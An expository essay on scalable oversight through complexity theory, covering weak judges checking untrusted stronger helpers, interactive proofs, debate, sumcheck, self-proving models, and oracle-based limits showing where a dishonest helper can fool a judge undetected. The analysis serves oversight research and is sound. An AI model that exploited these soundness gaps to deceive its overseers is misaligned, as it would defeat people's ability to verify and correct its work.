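# What a weak judge can verify with a stronger, untrusted helper: complexity limits on debate and recursive oversight

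## What does it mean for a weak judge to check a stronger helper?

A company has an AI system draft a contract of several hundred pages, and one employee must decide whether the draft is sound. She cannot read all of it, and if one of 2,000 sentences is defective, checking 20 at random gives her only a 1% chance of finding it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), which uses this example, notes that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. The AI system can defend its draft at any length she likes, but she has no independent reason to believe it. Researchers in AI safety call the general problem scalable oversight: how people, or weaker AI systems that they trust, can supervise systems whose work they cannot check directly. Researchers in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory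 problems require, have worked on an abstract form of it since the 1980s.

In the abstract form, a weak, trusted judge makes the decision, and a stronger, untrusted helper tries to convince the judge. The technical literature calls them the verifier and the prover. A protocol fixes what each may send, in what order, and how the judge reaches a verdict. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, frames oversight in nearly the same words, as the question of whether a trusted verifier with bounded computing power can learn to solve tasks by interacting with a more powerful prover that it does not trust.

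A protocol must be complete, meaning that an honest helper can get the judge to accept a true claim, and sound, meaning that no dishonest helper can get the judge to accept a false one, except with small probability. A judge could achieve the first alone by accepting every claim, or the second alone by rejecting every claim. Soundness allows for some error because the judge may choose its questions at random, so a dishonest helper sometimes gets lucky. The size of the permitted error matters little, because the judge can shrink it by repeating the protocol. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that a cheating helper succeeds in their protocol with probability at most 1/3, while an honest one always succeeds. If the judge runs such a protocol twenty times with fresh random choices and accepts only if the helper succeeds every time, a cheating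 helper's chance falls to at most (1/3)^20, or about one in 3.5 billion.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, credit the idea of an interactive proof to two 1985 papers, one by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and the other by László Babai. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, later proposed treating the supervision of AI systems as a proof system, with a human as the judge and two AI models that argue against each other as the helpers.

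### Claims that come with a certificate

Theorists usually model a weak judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length n of the question, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2^n steps would take a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second about 40,000 years. The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve unaided. For example, the judge can work out without a helper whether a rail map connects two given stations.

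The simplest protocol with a helper consists of one message. The helper claims that 8,051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers, and sends 83 and 97. The judge checks that both numbers are greater than 1, multiplies them, gets 8,051 and accepts. Completeness holds because every composite number has such a pair for the helper to send. Soundness holds with no error at all, since for a prime number no pair passes the check, whatever the helper's cunning or motives. The judge also learns nothing about how the helper found the factors, and needs to learn nothing. (Here there is a shortcut: 8,051 is 90² − 7², which is 90 − 7 times 90 + 7.)

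Problems with this structure make up the class NP. A problem belongs to NP if there is a polynomial-time judge V such that, for every question x,

the answer to x is "yes" if and only if there is a string w, of length polynomial in the length of x, with V(x, w) = 1.

The string w is the certificate, in this case the pair of factors. A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula in 100 true-or-false variables has a setting that makes the whole formula true. A helper who knows such a setting sends it, and the judge plugs it into the formula to check. Compositeness is a slightly atypical member of NP because polynomial-time tests can tell composite numbers from primes without any factors, so it illustrates how the protocol works but is a poor example of how much a helper can add.

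Mathematical proofs fit the same pattern when written out in full formal detail. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with the company's model Claude. According to IBTimes' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the formal version runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Members of the Lean community certified it within a day, and the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood it. The checker doesn't need to understand the proof, because it only confirms that each line follows from earlier ones, which is routine and takes a predictable amount of work.

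Suppose the helper instead claims, correctly, that 8,053 has no factors other than 1 and itself. No single number proves this the way a factor would prove the opposite. The obvious proof is to divide 8,053 by each of the 24 primes up to 89 and find a remainder every time. For a 200-digit prime, the same method would take more than 10^97 divisions. Primality also has short proofs, but it took a theorem to find them. No one has found a way to give short proofs that a formula is unsatisfiable, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists in general. For a formula with 100 variables, the obvious method is to check all 2^100 settings.

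The contract has the same asymmetry on a smaller scale. A helper who says that the draft contains a defective clause can point to the clause, but one who says that it contains none has nothing comparable to show. The difference is that reading the whole contract takes time proportional to its length, which is well within polynomial time but still more than the person can spare. In cases like this, "polynomial time" overstates what the judge can do, and some of the protocols discussed later require far less of the judge.

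### The larger classes

Above NP, the classes that matter for oversight are PSPACE, EXP, NEXP and RE.

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example from Irving and colleagues' paper is perfect play in a competitive game, such as Go, with a limit on the number of turns. The tree of possible games is exponentially large, but a program can explore it one line of play at a time and store only the current line.

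EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. One example is deciding whether a given program stops within N steps. An N close to 10^30 takes only thirty digits to write, so the question is short, but the straightforward way to answer it is to run the program for up to N steps.

NEXP relates to EXP as NP does to P. It contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time. One example is deciding whether copies of a given set of patterned square tiles can cover a floor N tiles wide and N tiles long with all touching edges matching, where N again has thirty digits. The proof is the finished floor, which an algorithm can check edge by edge, but the floor has up to 10^60 tiles.

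RE contains every problem whose "yes" answers some program will eventually confirm, with no limit on the time. The standard example is whether a given program ever stops. Running a program that stops will eventually confirm that it does, but running one that never stops may never give an answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every program.

Each class contains the one before it. A problem in P is in NP because the judge can ignore the certificate and solve the problem directly. NP lies inside PSPACE because an algorithm can try every possible certificate in turn, reusing the same memory for each. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a machine with a polynomial number of memory bits has only exponentially many states, and it would loop forever if it repeated one, so it must halt within exponential time. EXP lies inside NEXP because an exponential-time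 algorithm can solve the problem without a proof to check, and NEXP lies inside RE because an algorithm can search through all possible proofs.

Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXP, that NP is smaller than NEXP, and that NEXP is smaller than RE. Because P is smaller than EXP, at least one of the steps from P to NP, from NP to PSPACE, and from PSPACE to EXP must be a real increase. Nobody has proved which, although most experts believe all three are. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question of whether P equals NP as unsolved in late November 2026.

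Two recent claims by AI companies concern related questions. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, requires exponential time. The claimed algorithm's running time is between polynomial and exponential, so it would leave P versus NP open. Two of the hypothesis's originators were among the specialists who had agreed to examine the proof, and Guan and colleagues also list the result as under review. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the other claim, that Claude proved an algebraic counterpart of "P is smaller than NP". The proof passed a check in Lean, but according to Anthropic, no human mathematician had checked it.

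How much a helper adds to oversight depends on the unproved separations between complexity classes. A theorem that gives the judge a protocol for every problem in PSPACE is true whether or not those separations hold. But if P equaled PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge could solve all of those problems without a helper.

Irving and colleagues used the lower part of this ladder to sort the tasks that people train AI systems to do. They compared tasks a person can demonstrate, such as labelling an image, to P. They compared tasks a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a simulated robot's backflip, to NP. In harder cases, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, the objection that reveals the flaw may itself be flawed, and so on. If answers and objections can alternate for a polynomial number of turns, the corresponding class is PSPACE.

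### What it takes for a protocol to "reach" a class

A type of protocol reaches a class if every problem in the class has a judge and a set of rules that make the protocol complete and sound. A lower bound on the protocol's power is the claim that it reaches a class, and an upper bound is the claim that no problem outside the class has such a judge and rules. (Elsewhere in complexity theory, a "lower bound" usually concerns the least effort a problem requires.) For protocols with one message and a judge that uses no randomness, both bounds hold for NP by definition. With more messages, they need separate proofs, and a paper may contain only one of them. Irving and colleagues' main theorem is a lower bound. It shows that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that a debate, played optimally, gives the right answer.

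The upper bound is useful in practice because it marks the point past which better arguments cannot help. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds in both directions for a judge who reads only a very small number of bits, one that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. The problems such a judge can decide are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slight enlargement of PSPACE that allows some fixed advice for each length of question. All of these bounds describe how effort grows over an unlimited family of questions, not the effort needed for a single contract or a single number.

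A lower bound can also hold when no usable helper exists. "Optimal play" means that each helper uses the best possible strategy, however much computation that takes. An optimal player of turn-limited Go on ever larger boards is mathematically well defined, but nobody expects to build one. Even when the certificate is a number's factors, the judge can still multiply them quickly as the numbers grow, but the honest helper must find them, and nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm for doing so on an ordinary computer. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE.

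Later work therefore puts different limits on honest and dishonest helpers. In the definition that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras adopted in 2023, the honest helper must succeed in polynomial time, even against a dishonest helper with unlimited time. This is demanding, but it makes both guarantees more valuable, because completeness requires only polynomial-time work from the honest helper and soundness holds however much computation the dishonest one uses. Several of the protocols that Chen and colleagues construct have weaker soundness, which holds only against dishonest helpers that run in polynomial time.

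### Human judgment as an oracle

In all the examples so far, the judge could check the certificate itself because multiplication and logic have explicit rules. Lean is also limited to what can be stated in explicit rules. As NDTV explains, it checks whether a proof establishes the statements encoded in its files, but someone else has to decide whether those statements capture what the paper claims. There is no accepted way to encode whether a clause says what the parties meant.

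Complexity theorists handle such cases with an oracle, a black box that answers questions in one step. Formally, it is a function O that takes a string of some length l and returns 0 or 1, and the parties can query it but cannot see how it works. Human judgment is a natural candidate because people can answer a question about a clause, but nobody can write out the rule behind their answers as a formula or a program. An oracle models an overseer's ability to ask questions and get answers, with each question taking some effort.

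An oracle can also stand for an external database such as the web, as in Chen and colleagues' paper, and it can be used to count human labour. In the 2023 model of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, a query by the judge represents a question to a human rater, while a query by a helper represents the AI model's prediction, learned in training, of what a person would answer. Only the judge's queries take up a person's time. In the contract example, the aim is a protocol in which the rater sees a fixed number of sentences, however long the document is. Some of the best-known theorems about interactive proofs do not hold in general when an oracle is involved, including the theorem that a single untrusted helper can prove anything in PSPACE.

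## How much can one untrusted helper prove to a weak judge?

When the rules of a problem are explicit, a single untrusted helper can prove any true claim in PSPACE to a polynomial-time judge, but cannot do this for any problem outside PSPACE. Theorists write this as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with one helper. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) recall in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that before this result, researchers generally believed IP was not much larger than NP, so that a judge would gain little from questioning a helper instead of reading a certificate.

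### Questions the helper cannot predict

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an NP certificate to a proof in a book, which a reader can check but cannot question. Letting the judge ask questions helps only if it chooses them at random. If the questions follow a fixed rule, the helper can work them all out beforehand and write down the whole conversation, which is then just another certificate.

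Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP*=RE*, illustrate this with a problem about networks. Two rail maps have the same shape if renaming the stations on one produces the other. A helper can prove that two maps have the same shape by sending the renaming, but nobody knows a short certificate that works whenever the shapes differ. To test a claim that the shapes differ, the judge secretly picks one of the maps by coin flip, scrambles its station names at random, and asks the helper which map it started from. If the shapes differ, a sufficiently powerful helper can always tell. If they are the same, the scrambled map is equally likely to have come from either, so the helper is right half the time, whatever its computing power. A helper who falsely claims that the shapes differ has about a one in a million chance of answering twenty rounds correctly.

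This protocol works only because the judge hides its coin flip, but interactive proofs in general don't need secrecy. Lund and colleagues cite a theorem by Goldwasser and Michael Sipser that any interactive proof can be converted into one where the judge's messages are just its random choices, sent in the open. The helper still cannot see a choice before the judge makes it, and the protocol behind IP = PSPACE depends on that.

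### Checking a count without counting

The formula "x OR y" is true for three of the four settings of its variables, all except x = y = 0. A judge can easily check all four, but a formula with 100 variables has 2^100 settings. The sumcheck protocol lets a helper prove how many settings make a formula true without the judge having to count them. The version used here is from Babai, Fortnow and Lund's *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*.

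The judge begins by turning the formula into a polynomial. It replaces "NOT a" with 1 − a, "a AND b" with ab, and "a OR b" with a + b − ab. The example becomes

p(x, y) = x + y − xy.

With 1 for true and 0 for false, p agrees with the formula on all four settings, so the number of satisfying settings is p(0,0) + p(0,1) + p(1,0) + p(1,1) = 3. But p also has values at points such as (5, 7), where the formula is undefined, and the judge will use those points to test the helper. The judge and helper calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101.

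The helper claims that the total is 3. It adds up p over y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x as a variable X, and sends the judge the result, X + 1. The judge substitutes 0 and 1 for X and gets 1 + 2 = 3, which matches the claim. The judge still doesn't know whether X + 1 is the right polynomial, so it picks a random number, say 5. The polynomial equals 6 there, so the helper must now defend the claim that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) = 6.

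The helper then sends p(5, Y), which is 5 − 4Y. The judge again substitutes 0 and 1, gets 5 + 1 = 6, and picks another random number, say 7. The helper's polynomial gives 5 − 28 = −23, which is 78 modulo 101. No variables are left, so the judge can evaluate p(5, 7) itself. It gets 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, the same value, and accepts.

Suppose the helper claims 4 instead. The true polynomial X + 1 would fail the judge's check, since 1 + 2 is not 4, so the helper must send a different one. The judge accepts only polynomials of the expected degree, which here are straight lines. The helper might send 2X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at X = 0. When the judge picks X = 5, the false line gives 11, but the true value is 6. The helper must now defend 11. The true line 5 − 4Y would fail the check, so the helper sends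 another false line, perhaps 5 + Y. At Y = 7 this line gives 12, but the judge computes 78 from the formula and rejects the claim.

A cheating helper escapes detection only if the judge happens to pick a point where a false line meets the true one. Each of the two rounds has at most one such point among 101, so the helper escapes with probability at most 2/101, or just under 2%, whatever its strategy.

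The judge must pick its number after the helper sends its polynomial. A helper who knew in advance that the judge would pick 5 could send 57X + 24. Its values at 0 and 1 are 24 and 81, which add up to 105, or 4 modulo 101, and its value at 5 is 309, or 6. The false total would pass the judge's check, and the helper could answer truthfully from then on.

Babai and colleagues bound the probability that a false claim escapes detection by dm/|I|, where m is the number of variables, d is the polynomial's maximum degree in each variable, and |I| is the size of the set from which the judge draws random numbers. For a formula with 100 variables and 1,000 symbols, the polynomial has degree below 1,000, and the judge can work modulo a prime larger than 2^100, which also keeps different counts distinct. The bound is then less than 10^−25, after 100 rounds and a single evaluation of the formula. If the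 helper's claimed count is zero, this amounts to a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Nobody has found short certificates for such claims in general.

*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalises the protocol in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, so a computer can check its proof. But in the last step the judge needs the formula's value at (5, 7), and a formula that contains an oracle for human judgment may have no meaningful value there.

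### From counting to PSPACE, and no further

Lund and colleagues' original protocol checks a different count, the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s. If the matrix records which of N workers can do which of N jobs, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job that they can do. The helper breaks a claim about a large matrix into claims about smaller ones. The judge then merges those claims two at a time, by drawing a line through the two matrices and asking about a random point on it. If either claim was false, the merged claim is almost certainly false too.

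Together with earlier theorems about counting, this protocol covers every problem of the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z...", as long as the number of alternations is fixed. In turn-limited Go, the number of alternations grows with the number of turns, because Black can force a win if there is a first move such that for every reply there is a second move, and so on. Adi Shamir extended the method to problems with a growing number of alternations, and so to all of PSPACE. In the polynomial, "for every y" becomes the product of the values at y = 0 and y = 1, and "there is a y" becomes the expression for OR applied to those two values. Each step can double the degree, so after 100 steps the helper might have to send a polynomial with 2^100 coefficients. Shamir added dummy variables to keep the degree low, and Alexander Shen later found another way to reduce it.

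These conversations are long, and probably have to be. Any fixed number of rounds can prove no more than two rounds can, which is why Beame and Lowd (2004), in *IP, PH, and PSPACE*, call the power of longer conversations surprising. Lund and colleagues point out that if a fixed number of rounds were enough for problems such as unsatisfiability, the hierarchy of alternating "there is" and "for every" problems would collapse to a low level, which most theorists think unlikely.

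The upper bound, that every problem with an interactive proof lies in PSPACE, is older and easier to prove. For a given question and judge, an algorithm can compute the highest probability with which any helper could make the judge accept by working through the tree of all possible conversations. It assigns 1 to each conversation that ends with the judge accepting and 0 to the rest. Where the helper speaks, the algorithm takes the largest value among the possible messages. Where the judge speaks, it averages the values, weighting each message by its probability, which it finds by running through all the judge's possible coin flips. If the final value is at least 2/3, the answer is "yes", and if it is at most 1/3, the answer is "no". As with the tree of Go games, the algorithm needs to store only one branch at a time, and each conversation is polynomially long, so polynomial space is enough.

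The same calculation gives the helper's best message at each turn, so an honest helper needs only polynomial memory, although it may need exponential time.

### Two helpers who cannot talk to each other

If the judge can question two helpers separately, the class of problems it can verify grows from PSPACE to NEXP. Babai and colleagues proved this result, known as MIP = NEXP. The helpers may agree on a strategy beforehand, and neither has to be honest, but they cannot communicate once the questions begin.

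A lone helper can adapt each answer to earlier questions. To prevent this, the judge puts all its questions to one helper and then repeats one of them, chosen at random, to the other, who doesn't know what else the judge has asked. Unless both answer from a list fixed in advance, they will sometimes contradict each other, and the judge repeats the test until it would almost certainly catch them. The two helpers then act like a written proof, which can be exponentially long because the judge looks at only a few entries. For the tiling problem, the proof is the finished floor, which is so large that spot checks would almost never find a single mismatched edge. The helpers therefore answer from a low-degree polynomial that encodes the floor. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so most points the judge might check would reveal a false claim about the floor.

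The upper bound holds because a nondeterministic algorithm can guess both helpers' complete strategies and check them against all the judge's coin flips in exponential time. NEXP is known to be larger than P, so two helpers let the judge verify problems outside P, while the same claim for one helper depends on an unproved separation from P. But Babai and colleagues note that nobody has ruled out that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm could solve every problem in NEXP without helpers.

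Helpers who share entangled quantum particles can prove even more. Ji and colleagues showed that a judge facing two such helpers can check any claim in RE, including the claim that a program eventually stops. This theorem is called MIP* = RE, where the asterisk stands for entanglement. Entanglement might have been expected mainly to help cheaters coordinate, because measurements on entangled particles give correlated results at a distance without carrying any message.

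An ordinary judge has to write out its questions, which limits their length. In *NEEXP in MIP\** (Natarajan and Wright, 2019), the helpers instead obtain exponentially long questions by measuring their shared particles, and the judge only tests that they measured as instructed. Ji and colleagues built on this to compress one game into another, so that a judge with the resources to check n steps of a program can check 2^n steps. Repeating the compression leads to a game with no limit on the number of steps. The matching upper bound comes from an exhaustive search through ever larger quantum strategies, which eventually finds a good one if one exists. There is no limit on how many entangled particles the helpers may need, so the theorem gives no practical design for oversight.

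### Helpers with realistic budgets

In the sumcheck protocol, the honest helper has to add up the formula's values over all 2^m settings. For most purposes, an overseer needs only a proof that a polynomial-time program gave the stated output. The honest helper should do little more work than running the program, and the judge should do far less.

Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced these doubly efficient proofs in 2008. Their protocol treats the program as a circuit, a stack of layers in which each layer performs simple operations on the results of the one below. The helper begins with a claim about the output. A sumcheck reduces this to a claim about the layer below at a random point, and the process repeats until it reaches a claim about the input, which the judge checks by reading the input. The judge's work therefore grows with the number of layers and the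 length of the input, but hardly at all with the total number of operations. Adding a million numbers takes about a million operations, but only 20 layers if the circuit adds them in pairs.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2008 result as covering polynomial-size circuits with a regular layout and few layers. For these circuits, the judge runs in nearly linear time and the honest helper in polynomial time. A program whose steps each depend on the previous one has too many layers to benefit. Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum showed in 2016 that a fixed number of rounds is enough for programs that run in polynomial time but use little memory.

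Other protocols, which *State of the Art Report* (2023) calls argument systems, save more work by guaranteeing soundness only against polynomial-time cheaters. Chen and colleagues trace very efficient verification of this kind, for any claim in NP, to Joe Kilian's work of 1992 and Silvio Micali's paper of 2000. In Kilian's protocol, the helper writes a long, redundant proof in which any error spoils a large share of the positions. It sends the judge only a short fingerprint of this text, computed with a cryptographic hash function. The judge then names a few random positions, and the helper reveals their contents along with data that ties them to the fingerprint. To change an entry after sending the fingerprint, the helper would need two texts with the same fingerprint, which exist but which nobody knows how to find efficiently. Micali removed the need for conversation by having the helper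 derive the judge's random choices from the fingerprint itself.

Blockchains now use descendants of these protocols called SNARGs (succinct non-interactive arguments). Their soundness depends on an unproven assumption about what a cheater cannot compute, and that assumption is harder to trust when the cheater could be a highly capable AI system. Guan and colleagues raise this worry and cite a recent result, found by AI and still under review, that would give a faster attack on the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem if the claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Much deployed cryptography depends on that problem being hard. The attack would not directly break Kilian's protocol, which needs only a secure hash function, but the protocol would fail against a helper who could find two inputs with the same hash.

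### Models that learn to prove their answers

All these theorems guarantee that an honest helper exists. Amit and colleagues asked whether a machine learning model could learn to be one. Their "self-proving model" gives an answer and then proves it to a fixed judge, a hand-written algorithm shown to be sound.

Soundness is the stronger guarantee because it holds for every question and every model. The judge rejects any wrong answer with high probability. Completeness holds only on average over a given distribution of questions. A model is β-self-proving if, on questions from that distribution, it produces an answer and convinces the judge with probability at least β. If the judge's soundness error is s, such a model must also answer correctly with probability at least β − s. A user can infer little about a particular answer from high average accuracy, but can run the judge on that answer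 to learn whether to rely on it.

Amit and colleagues trained small transformers, with 6.3 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The judge checks this sum and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, which is 6, so none can be larger than 6. By a theorem of Étienne Bézout, a suitable pair always exists.

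| Training | Correct answer | Proof accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Accepted proofs as examples | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the judge's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The second model was almost always right but failed to prove its answer for about four in ten pairs of numbers. Reinforcement learning, which strengthened whatever the model had done when the judge accepted, slowly raised the share of answers it proved, reaching 79.3% after four million iterations, according to the paper's text. Showing the model intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm worked much better and took only 100,000 iterations. The models also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than their training examples had shown, so they had learned more than how to copy out the algorithm.

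The experiment tests whether a model can learn to produce proofs. It does not test the power of interaction, since the proof is a single message and the judge could have found the divisor itself with Euclid's algorithm. Each new task also needs its own judge and, with these methods, its own trained model.

The training idea has spread much further than the proofs. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. By then, developers had widely adopted reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores a language model's outputs during training. Amit and colleagues regard this as an implementation of their method and list uses in medical reasoning, computer vision and robotics. But the program commonly compares the model's final answer with a stored correct one. This can make the model more accurate, but a user with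 a new question still gets no proof to check. Systems that write proofs in Lean are closer to the original definition, because the checker examines each proof they deliver.

Other researchers have changed the judge. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the judge along with the helpers, so nobody has to write it by hand, but it no longer comes with a proof that it is sound. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses a person as the judge, who reviews a model's answer and may make mistakes. Chen and colleagues keep an algorithm as the judge but let it consult an oracle, because self-proving models cover only computations that already have interactive proofs.

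## What changes when the judge relies on human judgment?

The sumcheck protocol ends with a calculation that the judge must do without the helper. In the example with "x OR y", the judge worked out p(5, 7) from the formula. Suppose a person's judgment replaces the formula. Let x be 1 if a lease allows the landlord to enter without notice, and 0 if it doesn't. Let y be 1 if the lease allows the landlord to raise the rent at will, and 0 if it doesn't. Let H(x, y) be 1 if a tenants' adviser would object to the lease, and 0 if she wouldn't. The adviser can give an opinion on each of the four possible leases, but the judge can't ask her about x = 5 and y = 7 because no lease has those values.

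The helper can still do its part. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable agrees with the adviser on all four leases, and its value at (5, 7) is

24·H(0,0) − 28·H(0,1) − 30·H(1,0) + 35·H(1,1).

If the adviser objects to every lease except the one with neither term, this comes to −23, or 78 modulo 101, as in the earlier example. The judge could calculate this value, but only by asking her about all four leases, which is the work the protocol was supposed to save. With 100 possible terms, the sum would include 2^100 opinions. Leaving out even one can make the result wrong. If the adviser also objected to the lease with neither term, for example, the value would change from −23 to 1. The judge can't get the value from the helper either, because it needs the value to catch the helper lying.

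A result relativizes if it stays true when every party has access to the same arbitrary oracle. *Relativization*, by Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues, traces the concept to a 1975 paper by Baker, Gill and Solovay, who constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. A proof that relativizes would have to hold for both oracles, so no such proof can settle whether P equals NP.

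Certificates still work when the judge has an oracle, because the judge can query it while checking them. The upper bound on what one helper can prove also carries over, because an algorithm with the oracle can still work through the tree of possible conversations. But the lower bound, that one helper can prove everything in PSPACE, does not carry over.

### One bad clause in a thousand

A counting argument shows that replacing the sumcheck protocol with a cleverer one would not avoid the problem. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is sound only if a certain lawyer would approve every one. A helper claims that the contract is sound, and the judge can ask the lawyer about k of the clauses. If one clause is bad and the judge picks k clauses at random, it finds the bad one with probability k/1,000, which is 2% for k = 20.

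Nothing the helper says can improve the guarantee. Suppose one lawyer would approve all 1,000 clauses of a contract, and another would reject only clause 637. An honest helper convinces the judge that the first lawyer would approve the contract. A dishonest helper can say exactly the same things about the second lawyer, and the judge can't tell the two cases apart unless it asks about clause 637.

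The judge may choose its questions one at a time, guided by the helper's arguments. But it asks at most k questions, so its probabilities of asking about each of the 1,000 clauses add up to at most k. For at least one clause, that probability is therefore k/1,000 or less, and a sound protocol must also work when that clause is the bad one.

The judge must be able to ask about at least 334 clauses to accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. If an honest helper must always succeed, the judge needs at least 667 clauses, or 990 to reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to 1%.

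The opposite claim, that the contract is unsound, takes only one question to the lawyer, because the helper can name the bad clause.

The counting argument assumes that the lawyer's opinion of one clause reveals nothing about her opinion of another. A real lawyer's opinions are often related. If 300 clauses use the same standard wording, for example, one answer may cover them all. The argument applies in full only when the oracle's answers have no such patterns, or when the judge doesn't know the patterns.

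### From one contract to complexity classes

A polynomial-time judge could ask about all 1,000 clauses, so a theorem about complexity classes needs a claim that covers exponentially many questions. Here the helper claims that the oracle answers "yes" to all 2^n strings of n bits. If n is 100, only one string has the answer "no", and the judge has time for n³ questions, or a million, its chance of finding that string by random sampling is less than 10^−24. The helper's claim belongs to coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates, because one string with the answer "no" refutes it. Unsatisfiability is also in coNP, since a setting that makes the formula true refutes the claim that none exists.

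Sipser and Fortnow (1988), in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, constructed an oracle relative to which some problem in coNP has no interactive proof with one helper. PSPACE contains coNP relative to every oracle, so IP is smaller than PSPACE relative to this one. Fortnow recalls in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that he and Sipser then conjectured that coNP lacks interactive proofs even without an oracle. In 1989 he and three colleagues proved the opposite, using the algebraic methods that led to IP = PSPACE. Both results hold, so any proof of IP = PSPACE must use some property of explicit formulas that an arbitrary oracle lacks.

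Adding more helpers doesn't remove this limit if they can all be dishonest together. In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser proved that for some oracle, the coNP problem above (does the oracle answer "yes" to every string of length n?) has no interactive proof, even when the judge can question many helpers separately.

The proof builds the oracle in stages, one for each possible judge. Each stage picks n so large that there are more than twice as many strings of length n as the judge has time to ask about, and provisionally sets the answer for each of these strings to "yes". If no helpers can convince the judge that every answer is "yes", the answers stay as they are, and the judge has failed to accept a true claim. Otherwise, the proof finds a string that the judge asks about in fewer than half of its possible runs and changes that string's answer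 to "no". The claim is now false, but the same helpers still convince the judge far too often. Even if questioning the helpers separately forces them to give consistent answers, they can still agree on false ones.

Fortnow later doubted that this was the right way to give the judge access to the oracle. Several helpers can together represent an exponentially long proof, which might contain oracle questions too long for a polynomial-time judge to ask. But he noted that the result holds even if the judge can ask them. The theorem MIP = NEXP therefore doesn't relativize, and neither does MIP* = RE, whose proof also depends on encoding computations as polynomials.

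Since Fortnow and colleagues designed their oracle to defeat every judge, one might hope that most oracles are easier to work with. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, which appeared in a journal in 1994, showed that they are not. If a fair coin flip decides each of the oracle's answers, then the following hold with probability 1:

- IP is strictly smaller than PSPACE.
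- IP does not contain all of coNP.
- MIP is strictly smaller than NEXP.

For the first of these, they used the question of whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of strings of length n. An algorithm can count the "yes" answers in polynomial memory by going through the strings one at a time. Changing any single answer changes the result, and the judge can ask about only a tiny share of the strings.

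The second needed a different question, because a random oracle almost never answers "yes" to every string, so a judge who always rejected that claim would nearly always be right. The new question is whether each of 2^(n/2) marked-out blocks, with n/2 strings per block, contains at least one "no". This is true for about 37% of random oracles, and changing the answers in one block can make it false.

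Chang and colleagues also found that the difficulty disappears if the judge needs only the slightest advantage over guessing. Suppose the helper claims that a computation gets from one memory state to another in 1,024 steps. The judge asks for the state at the halfway point. If the claim is false, at least one of the two halves must be wrong. The judge flips a coin to choose a half, asks for the state at its midpoint, and repeats the process. After ten coin flips, only one step is left, which the judge can check directly, querying the oracle if necessary.

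The method works for every oracle and every problem in PSPACE, but its chance of catching a false claim may be only 1 in 1,024. The judge would then need about 710 repetitions for an even chance of catching it, which is little better than checking every step. For longer computations, the probability can be exponentially small. In debate, an opponent who knows which half is wrong chooses the half to check, instead of a coin.

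### Why cryptography does not restore the guarantee

Argument systems such as Kilian's let a judge verify ordinary computations with very little computation of its own, by guaranteeing soundness only against polynomial-time cheaters. In the contract example, however, the dishonest helper runs the honest helper's program with one of the lawyer's answers changed. This takes no more computation than being honest, so any limit on computing power that allows the honest helper also allows the dishonest one.

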